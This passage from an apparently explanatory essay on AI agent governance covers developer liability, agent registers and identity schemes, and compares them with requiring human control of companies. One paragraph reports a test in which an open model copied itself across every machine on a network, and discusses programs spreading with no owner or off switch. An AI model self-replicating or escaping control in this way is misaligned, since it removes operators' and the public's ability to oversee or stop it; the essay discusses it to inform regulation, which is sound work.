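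*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) presents a case for making developers criminally liable, without proof of fault, for harm to society as a whole. British law imposes this kind of liability for some chemical pollution. Blycha and colleagues report that California sued OpenAI under existing law in November 2026, after incidents that included the Hugging Face intrusion. The state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by developing and testing powerful models without adequate safeguards. A win for the state would show that a court can respond to dangerous AI without a change to company law.

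*The Agent Economy* (2026) objects that people who bear full liability for an agent will control it tightly and so limit its potential. Anyone worried about unsupervised companies would see that control as an advantage. The paper also suggests that agents could post cryptocurrency as collateral, which would remain available to victims if the operator disappeared. But a dangerous business would have to lock up a very large sum, as it would under a minimum capital rule.

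### Registers and identities for AI agents

Victims can't sue a deployer they can't identify. Arbel and colleagues would solve this through the A-corp's certificates, but a register could also cover agents that work for individuals or ordinary companies. Blycha and colleagues describe a proposal by Kevin Werbach with three levels of registration:

- **Basic registration** gives the agent a unique identifier.
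- **Standard registration** also records its function, its responsible deployer, the data it may use and its degree of autonomy. In return, the deployer receives some legal protection.
- **Full registration** adds a bond to pay for harm and a procedure for resolving disputes.

The legal protection would attract honest deployers, but it could become another liability shield if the bond were too small. Blycha and colleagues propose their own register, which would link every agent to a legal person and check the agent's authority before it acted. But a company can be that legal person, so two LLCs that own each other might satisfy the rule without naming a human.

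Governments had only begun to introduce these controls by late 2026. The EU's AI Act provides for a database of high-risk systems and their providers, but Blycha and colleagues think it probably misses most AI agents. They found no digital identity scheme in force anywhere that covered AI agents. A draft law presented to Vietnam's National Assembly in October would let officials link software to its owner or manager. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has begun work on identity for agents.

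Some of the most dangerous programs would never register. In a simplified test by Anthropic, where the computers were trivially easy to break into, an openly available model copied itself to all eight machines on a network in four of five trials. A program that spread this way outside a laboratory would have no responsible owner and no central off switch. Blycha and colleagues concede that registration could not stop it from taking over a computer. Registration could only make the program easier to refuse when it tried to buy computing power or sell its work, and only if most sellers and customers checked for registration.

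### How these rules compare with limits on companies

The table compares these rules with a requirement that every company have a human who can overrule its software.

| Rule | Does it reach an AI that has no company? | Does it reach a company whose operator has vanished? | Does it depend on cooperation between states? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of every company | No | Yes, if the state that chartered the company enforces it | Heavily, because founders can register elsewhere |
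| Law-following design | Yes, unless somebody retrains the model | Yes, as long as the training holds | Partly, because open models cross borders |
| Strict liability for deployers | Yes, if victims can find the deployer | Only through the company's assets, insurance or collateral | Partly, because a deployer's money may be abroad |
| Registration of agents | Only where others refuse unregistered agents | Yes, if registration lapses without a human to renew it | Partly, because states must recognise each other's registers |

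Rules on AI have the clearest advantage over rules on companies when a program operates without a company. They also depend less on cooperation when a business pays for access to a model on its developer's computers, because a state with power over the developer can then influence companies chartered anywhere, including one whose founder left years ago. This advantage disappears if the company runs an open model itself. Agents that meet on the open internet are even harder to control because, as Reid and colleagues point out, no central authority governs all of them.

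Liability is weakest where the operator has vanished, because victims may have only the company to sue. Requiring human control would give victims and the police a person to question. It would also help identify the deployer, since the person who can overrule the software is an obvious candidate.

The two kinds of rule could also enforce each other. If a state banned companies without human control, a law-following program would refuse to run one there, even if officials had not discovered the secret operating agreement. But the same program could lawfully run such a company under a charter from a state that allowed them. To prevent this, the strict state could require every agent that operates food machines in its territory to hold a registration that a human must renew each year. If nobody renewed it, landlords and suppliers would know to stop dealing with the company. Under the same rule,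 a donor who wanted software to run a charity forever would have to arrange for someone to renew its registration.
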